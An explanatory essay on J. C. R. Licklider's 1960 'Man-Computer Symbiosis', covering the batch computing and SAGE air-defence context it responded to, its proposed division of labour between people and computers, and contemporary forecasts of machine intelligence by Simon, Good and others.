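# Licklider's Human-Computer Symbiosis and the Breadth of Machine Cognition

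## What was Licklider reacting to in 1960?

Man-computer symbiosis is a close partnership in which a person and a computer think through a problem together, each doing what the other does badly. The term comes from the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who predicted in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that the main intellectual advances would come from such partnerships for some years. He did not say how long this period would last, but he thought it entirely possible that machines would afterwards outdo the human brain in most of its functions. Historians of computing usually treat the paper as an early argument for interactive computing, in which a person at a screen or keyboard gets an answer at once and can act on it. The paper also bears on a question that is still debated, which is how much a machine's success at a few demanding tasks shows about its ability to think in general.

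In 1960, most people who used a computer handed in a program and came back later for the printout. The largest exception was SAGE, an American air-defence network whose operators sat at screens connected to a computer. Licklider thought SAGE's designers had given those operators the wrong work. His proposal grew out of dissatisfaction with both ways of using computers.

### Batch computing

In the 1950s, people usually used large computers through batch processing. A user wrote the whole program in advance, punched it onto cards and left the deck with the machine's operators. *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011) describes how the Computation Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) processed these decks by the early 1960s. A small auxiliary computer copied the cards from many users onto a magnetic tape. The main machine read one job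 at a time off the tape, ran it and wrote the results to a second tape, which the small computer then printed. Each job had the entire main machine to itself while it ran, but its author was not there.

Computing centers used batch processing because a top IBM scientific machine of the period cost around $3.5 million and its owners wanted it running day and night. MIT had the use of its computer for one eight-hour shift, some forty other New England colleges shared another, and IBM kept the third. MIT's computing center opened in 1957 and had more work than it could handle by 1958 or 1959. Batch processing kept the machine busy, as Walden and Van Vleck point out, but it did little to help people get programs working faster, because a new program usually had to go through the queue several times.

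In *A Quick Service Computer*, John McCarthy (1959), a mathematician at MIT and one of the first researchers in artificial intelligence, put the delay at MIT at between 3 and 36 hours per run and worked out how it slowed debugging. A programmer hunting for an error may need to read only 20 of the machine's storage registers, but she cannot list them beforehand, because she has to read each one to know which to check next. At one register per run and three hours per run, the search takes 60 hours. So programmers had the machine print a thousand registers at a time and left most of the printout unread.

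Batch runs wasted machine time too. By McCarthy's estimate, an average debugging run lasted three minutes, long enough to execute every instruction of a 500-instruction program 14,000 times, while a person stepping through the program by hand would need to execute each instruction about ten times. The computer spent most of the three minutes converting numbers from one form to another and reading and writing tape. The older practice of giving one person sole use of the console had been worse, because the computer stood idle while the person thought. McCarthy proposed time-sharing, which divides one computer's time among many users so that each can interact with it directly. He estimated that replies within about a second would let people write programs five times as fast.

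McCarthy's point about debugging applies to any line of thought in which each answer decides the next question. Licklider's example was a commander directing a battle, who formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate an answer, which arrives as a sheet of numbers 20 feet long and only suggests a tactic worth exploring further. By then the battle is over. This schedule is slower than MIT's own, and Licklider surely chose it for effect, but a faster queue would not have removed a more basic difficulty. A batch program could branch only in ways its author had foreseen, and it stopped when anything else came up. This did little harm to people who could think a problem through beforehand, but it made the computer almost useless to anyone still working out what the problem was.

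### A psychologist at the console

Licklider came to computing from the study of hearing. He took degrees in psychology, mathematics and physics at Washington University in St. Louis and a doctorate at the University of Rochester in 1942, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider* (1998). He spent the war at Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory, studying how people hear, and moved to MIT in 1950.

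Licklider first became interested in computers as laboratory equipment. In *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), he said he had found speech surprisingly easy to understand even after he had flattened its sound waves into simple on-off pulses. He wanted to build arbitrary patterns of these pulses, a second or more at a time, but the circuits cost about $25 each and he could not afford enough of them. So he began slipping into laboratories where engineers were building digital computers, and he programmed those machines.

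In 1951 Licklider joined Project Charles, an MIT study of how to defend the country against bombers, which he said needed "one psychologist and 20 physicists". The study led to the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where he helped set up a group, half experimental psychologists and half electrical engineers, that studied how to present information from radars and computers to the people who had to act on it. He probably saw more clearly than most psychologists of the time how much more information a machine could hold than a person could take in.

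Licklider was also modelling parts of the brain on analog computers, which represent quantities by continuously varying voltages, and he saw that they were inadequate for the work he wanted to do. Wesley Clark, who designed the Lincoln Laboratory's TX-2, an advanced experimental computer with display screens, suggested that he spend a couple of hours a day working at it. Accounts of Licklider's life make much of this encounter, but he remembered never getting many hours on the Lincoln machines. Still, he came away convinced that "I had to have one of those".

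In 1957 Licklider left for Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with perhaps forty employees, on the understanding that it would buy him a digital computer. The firm began with the cheapest one it could find, the LGP-30. Licklider gave it a model that his analog computer solved thirty times a second, and the LGP-30 took two and a half days and made mistakes. BBN then turned to the PDP-1, the first computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation, a company founded by former Lincoln Laboratory engineers. The PDP-1 had a screen, a light pen for pointing at it and soon a typewriter, and it cost a fraction as much as MIT's experimental machines.

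The sources differ on when the machine arrived. The Computer History Museum dates BBN's purchase to 1961, while Licklider thought the machine was delivered in 1959. He also recalled that the manufacturer let BBN use the prototype while it built the first production model. That would reconcile the dates, and it would mean that he had probably used an interactive machine at his own firm before his paper appeared.

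One episode from these years seems to have shaped his thinking as much as any machine. His student Jerry Elkind had run experiments on manual tracking, the skill of following a moving signal by hand. The results filled about a hundred sheets of graph paper, and although Elkind was sure they contained a pattern, nobody could look at them all at once. So they inked a heavy blob over every data point, spread the sheets across the floor of an MIT building and looked down from a mezzanine, where the pattern was obvious. Licklider told the interviewers that he often did a great deal of work just to get into a position to see something, and then saw it immediately.

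### SAGE

Licklider's main example of how not to combine people and computers was an air-defence network that grew out of the Soviet Union's atomic bomb test in August 1949. The Soviet Union also had bombers that could reach the United States over the Arctic. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history of the project, the physicist George Valley found that American defences relied on leftover wartime radars, spaced so widely that a low-flying bomber could slip between them. His committee proposed placing many radars close together and having them all report to a digital computer that would analyse the signals as they arrived. The manufacturers he telephoned thought he was a crackpot, but MIT was already building a computer, Whirlwind, that was fast enough to try the idea. In September 1950, Whirlwind displayed the track of a test aircraft from radar signals sent over a telephone line.

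The system that followed was called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Radars sent their readings by telephone line to direction centers, each responsible for one region of the country. At each center, an AN/FSQ-7, a 250-ton IBM computer, combined the readings into a single picture of the sky, calculated each aircraft's course and sent guidance to fighter planes and missile batteries. The Air Force declared the first of these computers operational in July 1958, and by 1963 the system had 24 direction centers. By then, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, missiles had replaced aircraft as the main threat.

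A SAGE direction center must have seemed very different to anyone used to batch processing. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked there, most of them at consoles connected directly to the computer. Everett, Zraket and Bennington, who worked on the system, report in *Sage* that the computer generated about two hundred different displays every two and a half seconds. An operator could choose among them, request special ones and send instructions back by pressing keys, and get a reply in seconds. SAGE had solved the problem of delay for people who were not programmers.

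### From "The Truly SAGE System" to a new phrase

Licklider first responded by asking what else a network like SAGE might do. In August 1957 he wrote a manuscript for an Air Force study titled "The Truly SAGE System, or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking". The pun was a mild criticism of SAGE, but he kept most of its architecture. He imagined centers that each had a large computer and a very extensive memory, with telecommunication lines linking the centers for related fields. Several people would use each computer at once by time-sharing. Licklider was among the first to use that word in this sense, some sixteen months before McCarthy's memo. Users would type, draw curves and write with a stylus on a large flat surface, as SAGE's consoles already allowed in some form. They would also speak to the computer through microphones, which was far beyond the engineering of the day.

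Licklider's centers would differ from SAGE mainly in who sat at the consoles. He put scientists, engineers and other "thinkers" first, ahead of maintenance staff, programmers and "impedance matchers", helpers who would run the equipment for others. (In electronics, impedance matching means fitting two circuits together so that a signal passes between them without loss.) Every SAGE operator served a single procedure, air defence, whereas the users of Licklider's centers would have no common procedure because each would bring a different problem.

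By the following year he had turned this into a criticism. Engineers in the 1950s tended to regard automation as the natural goal of any system that combined people with machines. Specialists in human factors, who studied how to fit machines to their operators, often had to plan for whatever work the engineers left to people. On 20 and 21 November 1958, a few months after the first direction center went into service, Licklider spoke for a committee on the roles of men in future Air Force systems. He opened with a joke about a president who presses a golden button and hears the computer announce, "I am glad that you asked me that question." Then he told his audience not to plan on having such a machine. He doubted that machines alone could soon take over mission planning or battle control, but he did not say that they never would.

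Licklider added that SAGE gave a poor preview of what the Air Force should want in the meantime. Its planners had conceived it as very largely automatic and had brought in its many operators mainly for tasks that turned out to be impractical for the computer, which made it "too much a matter of men aiding the machine". In 1960 he used "semi-automatic", the term in SAGE's name, for any system that its designers meant to be fully automatic and in which people do the tasks that could not be automated.

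The people who built SAGE described the same operators differently. Everett and colleagues write that many tasks in a direction center remained with people because they were "better performed by the man", above all tactical judgments such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons. Their list also includes relaying the computer's output by telephone and radio, which gives Licklider some support. They explain elsewhere that SAGE kept voice calls where automation was unnecessary, too expensive or not feasible. Licklider's charge looks fair for much of the staff but less so for the commanders, who made decisions with the computer's help. He knew this, and in 1960 he cited SAGE as a system in which the computer suggested courses of action to people.

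The November 1958 report is also the earliest known document to contain the phrase "man-computer symbiosis". Licklider described it there as something the committee had "been referring to", so its members had probably been using the phrase since at least that summer. The Air Force, which had paid for SAGE, also provided most of the support for the 1960 paper.

### Narrow success and general competence

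The AN/FSQ-7 computer could track every aircraft over a region, which no roomful of clerks with telephones and plotting boards could do, but it still needed an officer to judge whether an aircraft was hostile. Its tracking was a narrow success, meaning performance at or above human level on one task or a restricted family of tasks. In 1960 Licklider mentioned a clearer example, Herbert Gelernter's program for the IBM 704, which proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. Licklider counted it among several programs that could rival people "in restricted areas".

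General cognitive competence is the ability to handle the wide range of mental tasks that people handle, including unfamiliar ones. Any of those Brooklyn students had it. A girl who had just finished her geometry proof could go to lunch, watch two friends play a card game she had never seen, and join in after a few hands. Licklider described people as capable of "programming themselves contingently" when they received new information, whereas the computers he knew could follow only the instructions they already had.

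## What did Licklider mean by man-computer symbiosis?

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology and began his 1960 paper with the example of the fig tree. Only one insect pollinates it, a tiny wasp whose larvae live and feed in the tree's ovaries, so the tree needs the wasp to reproduce and the wasp needs the tree for food. He cited a dictionary that defined symbiosis as two dissimilar organisms living together in intimate association. He hoped that brains and computers would work together as closely in not too many years, but said no such partnership existed yet.

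Licklider's case for symbiosis depended on the partners being "dissimilar". He thought people and computers were worth coupling because each could easily do what was hard for the other, and partners with the same strengths would have had much less to offer each other. His argument did not require the partners to be equals, and they don't have to be equals in biological symbiosis either. *How to be a dioecious fig* explains that in fig species with separate male and female trees, a wasp can breed only in the figs of a male tree and leaves no offspring if she enters a female fig.

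### Two arrangements that are not symbiosis

Licklider first distinguished symbiosis from the older idea of "mechanically extended man", which J. D. North, who ran the British firm Boulton Paul Aircraft, had written about in 1954. In this kind of system, the human supplies all the direction and the machine only extends his arm or eye. In a powered gun turret, for example, the gunner picks the target, follows it and decides when to fire, while motors swing guns too heavy to aim by hand. Licklider argued that the human is the only organism in such a system, and everything else is there to help him.

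He also ruled out semi-automatic systems, such as SAGE, in which people do whatever the engineers could not automate. The people in them were "there more to help than to be helped", and he suggested that North might call these systems "humanly extended machines". An operator's duties need not add up to a sensible job, because nobody chose them to suit a person, and they change whenever the engineers automate another task.

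Later accounts sometimes blur the distinction between man-computer symbiosis and semiautomatic systems. *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, an otherwise careful encyclopedia biography, says he coined the phrase to denote semiautomatic systems that include human factors, a meaning the 1960 paper expressly rejects. The historian Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, comes closer in reading the phrase as a protest against automation. But Kita also notes that Licklider was happy to automate a great deal. He objected to making full automation the goal and then fitting people in where it failed.

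### Formulating problems and keeping up with events

Licklider wanted the partnership to help with formulative thinking, or working out what the problem is. He credited the French mathematician Henri Poincaré with the remark that the question is not what the answer is but what the question is. Ordinary programs already helped people solve problems they could think through beforehand, but many problems are very hard to think through in advance. He expected people to solve these faster by intuitive trial and error, while the computer turned up flaws in their reasoning or unexpected turns in the solution. He thought there were other problems that nobody could formulate at all without a computer's help.

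Suppose a doctor suspects that a town's water is making people ill. She plots the cases by street and sees that they cluster on one side of town. She then plots them by water main and finds no match. When she plots them by week, she sees that they rise and fall with the school term, so her question is now about the school. A program written at the start would have tested the water thoroughly but never plotted the cases by week.

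Licklider's other aim was to bring computers into thinking that has to keep pace with events, which he called thinking in "real time". His example was a commander whose battle ends long before the computer's answer arrives. The computer runs for less than six minutes of a schedule that lasts more than a week, so almost all the delay comes from the steps around the calculation, and a faster computer would hardly help. Licklider wanted people to be able to think with a computer as they would "with a colleague whose competence supplements your own", which requires quick exchanges.

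Licklider did not think everyone needed symbiosis with a computer. He guessed that a corporation president would take it up only as a hobby, because business usually moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences. A military commander, however, might have ten minutes to make a critical decision. Licklider admitted that it was easy to overdramatize the idea of a ten-minute war, but he thought it dangerous to count on having longer.

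Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems and to help them make decisions in real time. A person may need one kind of help without the other. A chemist may spend a year on a badly formulated problem with no deadline, while an air-defence officer may have a clear problem and half a minute to solve it. Licklider treated the two aims as closely related because both call for a quick exchange that the person can redirect at any point. In the paper's summary, he calls for cooperation "without inflexible dependence on predetermined programs", so fast replies of the kind SAGE already gave would not have satisfied him.

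### The 1957 self-study

Licklider's proposal assumes that a computer would improve thinking if people could bring it into the process, and he accepted that he had to justify this assumption. He looked for a time-and-motion study of technical thinking, like those industrial engineers made of factory work, but found nothing comparable. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what one "moderately technical person", himself, did during the hours he regarded as work.

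Licklider soon found that the main thing he did was keep records, and recording that in the detail he had planned would have led to an infinite regress, so he settled for less detail. He still concluded that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, to make a decision or to learn something he needed to know. He spent much more time finding information than digesting it. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them, but once the graphs were finished he saw the relations immediately.

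In one case he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise. Each experiment had produced a curve relating intelligibility to the speech-to-noise ratio, but no two experimenters had defined or measured that ratio in the same way. Licklider spent several hours calculating to put the curves into comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

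This is thin evidence. Licklider was both the only subject and the observer, and he decided which hours counted as preparation. The paper gives no total number of hours and no breakdown of the 85 per cent. He was not neutral either, since in the same year he was arranging for BBN to buy him a computer and drafting his "Truly SAGE System". He was open about most of these weaknesses, calling the sampling inadequate and saying that he hoped his pattern was not typical but feared it was. The study still mattered to him. When Aspray and Norberg asked him in 1988 where the paper had come from, he said it was based on measurements he had made on himself.

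The 85 per cent may also have been less mechanical than he made it sound. Someone had to read six papers, notice that their definitions differed and work out how to convert between them before any routine calculation could begin. In the same interview, Licklider recalled that he could often tell how such work would turn out before he had quite finished it. If so, he gained some of his understanding while plotting, and a machine that produced the finished graph might have removed some of the thinking along with the drudgery. It might equally have let him look at ten graphs in the time he used to spend on one. His study cannot show which effect is larger.

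#### How much faster could the work go?

Licklider did not calculate the gain, but his figure allows a rough estimate. Take 100 hours of work, of which 85 go into preparation and 15 into everything else. If a machine did all the preparation in no time, the 15 hours would remain, and the work would go 100/15, or about 6.7 times as fast. That is the ceiling. If the machine did the preparation ten times as fast, it would take 8.5 hours, the whole job would take 23.5, and the gain would be about 4.3 times. In general, when the machine speeds up preparation by a factor of *s*,

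overall gain = 1 / (0.15 + 0.85/*s*)

Computer designers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program can gain from extra processors. The returns diminish, so a machine that prepared material a hundred times as fast would raise the gain only from 4.3 to 6.3.

The result is sensitive to Licklider's estimate. If preparation had taken 70 per cent of his time, the maximum gain would be 3.3, and a machine that did this work ten times faster would give 2.7. At 95 per cent, the maximum would be 20 and the same machine would give 6.9. Time spent instructing the machine also matters. Licklider spent some of his hours explaining graphs to an assistant, and if explaining things to a computer had taken ten of the original hundred hours, the gain from the tenfold machine would fall from 4.3 to about 3.

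The calculation also assumes that Licklider would keep doing the same work, which he doubted. He wrote that "clerical feasibility, not intellectual capability" had determined, to an embarrassing extent, what he did and did not attempt. A scientist who knows that a comparison will take a week of arithmetic may never make it. This was probably the most important thing he noticed, but he could not measure it, because a log of working hours doesn't include the comparisons a scientist skips.

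He also could not hand the clerical work to the computers of 1957. The individual operations were routine, but he had to apply them to different material in a changing order that he could not foresee. Each new step would have needed a new program, and writing one to convert six sets of measurements might well have taken longer than converting them by hand. He needed a machine that he could redirect between steps.

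### Who does what

Licklider based the division of labour on a comparison of people and computers. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices" because they make errors and take in and give out information slowly, but noted that their nervous systems have very many channels working at once. Computers are fast and accurate but can perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time. People speak languages with 20 to 60 elementary symbols and much repetition, and they talk about whole objects and actions. Computers usually work with two symbols and no repetition, and have no inherent grasp of objects or actions. He warned that generalizing about computers was hazardous because their capabilities were increasing almost daily, and that generalizing about people was perhaps as hazardous.

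He then described what each partner would do. The table arranges his list by the stage of the work.

| Stage | People | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Set goals, supply motivation, ask questions, form hypotheses | Turn hypotheses into models that data can test |
| Finding material | Recall that someone did relevant work in about 1947, and roughly where it appeared; point to likely data | Answer questions; present data for the person's approval |
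| Working it out | Think of mechanisms, procedures and models | Simulate the mechanisms, carry out the procedures, transform data, plot graphs, interpolate and extrapolate |
| Judging | Define criteria, evaluate the computer's contributions, guide the line of thought | Make elementary evaluations of possible actions when there is enough basis for formal statistics |
| Diagnosis and pattern-matching | Lead | Do as much as it profitably can, with "clearly secondary status" |
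| The unexpected | Handle very unlikely situations; fill gaps where no routine applies | |

Licklider expected people's contributions to be "approximate and fallible, but leading", while the computer would do the routine work that fills the time between decisions. In 1988 he told Aspray and Norberg that he had been dividing the load "mainly heuristic versus algorithmic". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often works, such as looking first where a similar fault turned up last time. An algorithm is an exact procedure that a person or machine can follow to the end without judgment.

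Licklider called the function in the last row of the table one of the operator's most important in the systems of his day. Each unlikely event has a negligible probability, but he pointed out that their combined probability is often too large to ignore. Suppose a thousand different things can go wrong in a control room, each with a one in ten thousand chance of happening during a shift. If they are independent, at least one will happen in nearly one shift out of ten. No programmer will have written routines for all thousand, so the control room needs a person who can handle the events that have none.

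He expected the boundary between human and computer roles to blur in practice. In his example, a person and a computer both find relevant precedents for a decision, and the computer then suggests the course of action the person already favours, so it is hard to say which of them made the decision. He also qualified the most basic human role, writing that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

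The 1957 manuscript divides the work even less strictly. According to Kita, Licklider saw "little reason to restrict either the man or the machine" to the zone that at first seemed to be theirs. He even thought the two would be easier to couple if engineers developed the machine to resemble people in some ways, so he wanted the partnership to draw on research in artificial intelligence. He knew that the differences between people and the computers of 1960, which justified the partnership, could change. So it seems best to read the 1960 list as a design for the machines he could foresee, and to be wary of quoting it as a theory of what people will always do better.

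### Five prerequisites

The equipment and programs that this division of labour required did not exist. Licklider discussed five obstacles under the headings of speed, memory hardware, memory organization, language, and input and output.

He listed speed as an obstacle because a large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. His remedy was time-sharing. He returned to the linked computer centers of his 1957 manuscript, added the functions of a library, and thought they might exist by 1970 or 1975. Their users would share the cost of the memories and programs.

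Storing any appreciable part of the technical literature in those memories would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars. (A billion bits is 125 megabytes.) Licklider therefore proposed to store only the parts of papers that were easy to condense, such as quantitative results and references. People would still use books, and the computer would help find them. Much of the memory could also be permanent, either written once by the computer or supplied already filled, which would make it smaller and much cheaper than erasable memory.

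A large memory would be useless if the computer had to search it item by item. Licklider wanted the computer to find things by name or by pattern, and he described trie memory, which his BBN colleague Edward Fredkin had devised to make retrieval easy. Licklider explained to Aspray and Norberg that, for English words, each step has 26 cells, one for each letter. The cell for "m" holds a pointer to another set of 26, in which the cell for "a" points to a further set, and so on until a marker shows that the word is complete. "Man" and "manual" share their first three pointers. Looking up a word takes about as many steps as the word has letters, however many words the memory holds.

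A trie memory wastes space when it is small and improves as it fills. Fredkin tested this in an eight-hour simulation at Lincoln Laboratory, and the results were good enough that he was given another eight hours. The second run produced the same numbers because he had forgotten to change the starting point of the random number generator. Licklider liked tries because they suit the way people look for things. A reader who finds no entry for "Egan, J. P." can go back a step or two and find "Egan, James".

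He thought input and output equipment was the least advanced of all. Outside a few laboratories, hardly anyone had a better way to communicate with a computer than an electric typewriter, and he knew of nothing as convenient as a pencil and pad. He wanted a desk surface on which both the person and the computer could draw and write. The person would sketch a rough graph or table, and the computer would tidy it up, immediately replacing handwritten symbols with printed ones.

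A team would also need a large wall display. Licklider reported laboratory experiments in which operators who coordinated informally around one big display had important advantages over operators at separate consoles with a computer meant to coordinate their work. He was criticizing current practice, since separate consoles were more widely used.

Licklider included speech partly because generals and company presidents could hardly leave their work to learn typing. Laboratories had already built machines that recognized spoken digits with 98 per cent accuracy, but he estimated that a real partnership would need about 2,000 words, half of them technical terms. Specialists agreed that nobody could build such a recognizer yet. Some organizations would gladly have taken five years to develop one, provided that people spoke clearly and without an unusual accent.

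These requirements conflicted more than the paper suggests. Good displays placed heavy demands on a computer, and Kita points out that early time-sharing systems could not support interaction through graphics. A designer in the early 1960s could share a machine among many people or give one person a rich display, but could not easily do both.

### Courses and goals

Licklider suspected that language might be the most serious obstacle. He credited FORTRAN and other programming languages with letting people write instructions in something closer to human notation. But he thought real-time cooperation also needed a different principle, which he explained by contrasting instructions to computers, which "specify courses", with instructions to human beings, which "specify goals".

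An instruction by course sets out each step in order. To put his six speech curves on one scale this way, Licklider would have had to tell the computer to take the first number in the first experimenter's table, apply a certain correction, store the result, move to the next number, stop at the end of the table, and begin again on the next table with a different correction. An instruction by goal would be "put these six curves on the same scale so that I can compare them". From it, the listener learns something about why the speaker wants the job done and how to tell when it is finished. An assistant would work out the steps and know she was done when all six curves used one measure of the speech-to-noise ratio.

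Licklider illustrated this with a trip from Boston to Los Angeles, which few people would begin with the whole route specified. Adapting a principle from Norbert Wiener, he wrote that travellers to Los Angeles try continually to reduce the amount by which they are "not yet in the smog". Wiener was the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, and Licklider had attended his weekly discussion circle.

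The traveller in the joke compares where she is with where she wants to be, does something that narrows the gap, and compares again. If a bridge is closed, she takes another road, because her instructions didn't specify a route. A computer following a course would have stopped at the bridge and waited for someone to extend its program. Goals therefore suit formulative thinking, in which nobody can list the obstacles beforehand. They also require more knowledge from whoever receives them. The assistant can fill in what the request leaves out because she knows what the comparison is for, and a computer of 1960 had no such knowledge.

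Licklider saw two ways to have computers work from stated goals. One was to write programs that found their own steps. He mentioned problem-solving, self-organizing and "hill-climbing" programs. A hill-climbing program makes a small change, keeps it if the result is better and tries another if it is not. This method can miss the best solution. Licklider considered the work on such programs promising, though so far it had shown only that the approach was possible in principle. He was sure that computers would eventually devise and simplify their own procedures for reaching goals, within the loose limits of strategies people gave them, and he called the implications far-reaching.

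The other way was to give the computer a stock of ready-made, named routines that a person could call up and combine while working. She could ask for "matrix multiplication" and get the program for it. A trie memory could support this, since it can store a whole program under a name. This is not fully instruction by goals, because the person doesn't have to specify the steps inside each routine but still has to choose which routine comes next. The advantage is that she keeps control of the line of thought and doesn't need a program that can plan for her.

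Licklider thought this simpler approach could succeed earlier, and at first he found it puzzling that so few people were pursuing it. His explanation was that existing computers could not respond to such a language in any meaningful way, so nobody had much reason to develop one yet.

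## Did Licklider expect machines to outthink people?

Licklider seems to have thought it more likely than not that machines would one day manage without human partners. He dealt with the question in one paragraph of the 1960 paper, where he wrote that man-computer symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" for complex systems. His heading placed symbiosis between mechanically extended man and artificial intelligence, so he presumably expected artificial intelligence to replace it. He was more cautious about whether machines would outdo the brain in most of its functions, saying only that this seemed "entirely possible."

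Licklider thought it worthwhile to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence" by conceding that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He clearly wanted to move on to something else, so it is hard to tell whether he believed what he conceded. But by writing "(other)" he counted himself among the enthusiasts, which suggests he may have.

### Two programs

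Licklider supported the concession with his list of programs that could rival people in restricted areas. The only one he described was Gelernter's geometry program, which worked backwards from the statement to be proved. It looked for other statements from which that one would follow, then for statements that would yield those, until it reached the facts given in the problem. To prove that two lines have the same length, for instance, it could try to show that they are matching sides of two identical triangles.

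A figure with a dozen lines contains many triangles, and most attempts to prove a pair congruent lead nowhere. Gelernter therefore gave the program a diagram as coordinates for each point. If two triangles were plainly different in the diagram, the program dropped them and tried another pair. The diagram only guided the search, and the finished proof relied on the rules of geometry. This method worked very well for geometry but would have been no use for chess or planning an air raid.

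The General Problem Solver was an attempt to do without such devices. Herbert Simon, J. C. Shaw and Allen Newell wrote it in 1957 and intended it to be a universal problem solver, according to Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver*. Their method, means-ends analysis, compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference and looks up an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If the program cannot apply the operation yet, it makes removing the obstacle a new goal and applies the same method to it.

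Suppose the program has the statement "R and (if not P, then Q)" and has to turn it into "(Q or P) and R". One difference is that the first statement contains an "if" where the second has an "or", so the program uses a rule of logic to rewrite "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q". The parts are still in the wrong order, so it applies another rule to swap them, once inside the brackets and once outside.

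In principle, this procedure could work on any problem described in terms of states, differences and operations, not only on logic problems. But someone had to write that description for each new kind of problem, including the table matching each difference to the operations that reduce it. *The General Problem Solver*, a teaching note from Middlesex University, points out that the 1959 report on the program contains many solved logic problems.

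Licklider cited that report and wrote only that the program "may remove some of the restrictions". Even this proved too optimistic. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who says the field moved from general problem-solving systems to expert programs in the 1970s, partly because general ones were so hard to build. According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), Simon's own student Edward Feigenbaum led the move. Feigenbaum thought the key to intelligent machines was the specialized knowledge of chemists, doctors and other experts.

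### Fifteen years, or 10, or 500

Licklider conceded the distant future to machines, but he expected the partnership between people and computers to lead for "a fairly long interim". He based its length on the estimate of an Air Force study group that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

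Licklider had probably taken part in this study group. In November 1958, speaking for the Air Force committee that had been discussing symbiosis, he said that artificial intelligence would need 10 to 20 years to reach the same point. That range ends in 1978, slightly before the date he used in 1960.

The estimate also concerns a different level of ability from the concession. Machines that did "much" military problem solving on their own would still be far from outdoing the brain in most of its functions, and people working with computers might go on making the main advances for decades after such machines appeared. Licklider treated the arrival of these machines as the end of the interim and did not explain why.

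Taken literally, his figures allow the interim to end at any time between 1975 and 2465. This vagueness need not undermine his proposal, which required only that the interim last long enough to justify five years of development. Even ten years might have been enough.

Other forecasters of the period made bolder, or at least narrower, predictions. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or about 13 to 30 years. Muehlhauser cites Licklider as an example of the more cautious opinion that histories of AI tend to forget. He also reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which about a quarter expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. Licklider's "10 or 500" years would have covered nearly all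 their answers. In 1977 John McCarthy, an early optimist, told a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years".

### Simon's forecasts

The people who built the General Problem Solver expected much more of it than Licklider did. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of the address that Simon and Newell wrote in 1957 and Simon delivered. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. By then, they also predicted, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

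Simon told his audience that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had, though he warned that there were still very few successful examples. Licklider was looking at much the same handful of programs but thought that future was distant. Simon's chess prediction is the easiest to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

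The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to the address in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), which offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", "Never make negative predictions." Garvey reports that Bellman also called the forecasts magnificent but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they had a duty to alert intellectual leaders to developments only a decade off. The exchange appeared in June 1958, around the time Licklider's committee was beginning to talk about man-computer symbiosis. It is probably typical of the argument he wanted to avoid two years later.

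Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. So Simon published it in the same year as Licklider's paper, and his deadline was also 1980.

The forecast is more modest in context than it sounds. Simon distinguished between what machines would be able to do and what it would make economic sense to have them do, which he thought depended on comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 1,000 invoices or dig two trenches, while a person can check ten invoices or dig one trench. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to dig one trench it could check 500 invoices, while the person could check only ten. As long as machine time is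 scarce, it makes sense for the person to dig. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks this part of Simon's vision has held up remarkably well. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in flexible problem solving and in work that needs eyes, hands and legs on rough ground.

Simon expected more from machines than Licklider did, but his argument for dividing work with them holds up better as they improve. Licklider's argument depends on people and machines being good at different things, so it weakens as machines get better at the human part. Simon's still applies if machines are better at everything, provided there are not enough of them to do everything. His argument does not guarantee that people's share of the work will be pleasant or well paid.

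### Was symbiosis a protest against automation?

Kita reads "man-computer symbiosis" as a protest against automation, and the 1958 talk to the Air Force, with its golden button and complaint about SAGE, supports this reading well.

Kita also contrasts him with Ivan Sutherland, who in 1964 succeeded him as head of the Pentagon office that paid for much of America's computing research. Sutherland said that a laboratory where mathematicians prove theorems with a computer's help would become useless once a computer could prove them alone. But he expected systems that work without a human partner to take over "in the distant future", which is also when Licklider expected machines to dominate. This suggests that the two men disagreed less about the long-term future of computing than about what to build in the meantime.

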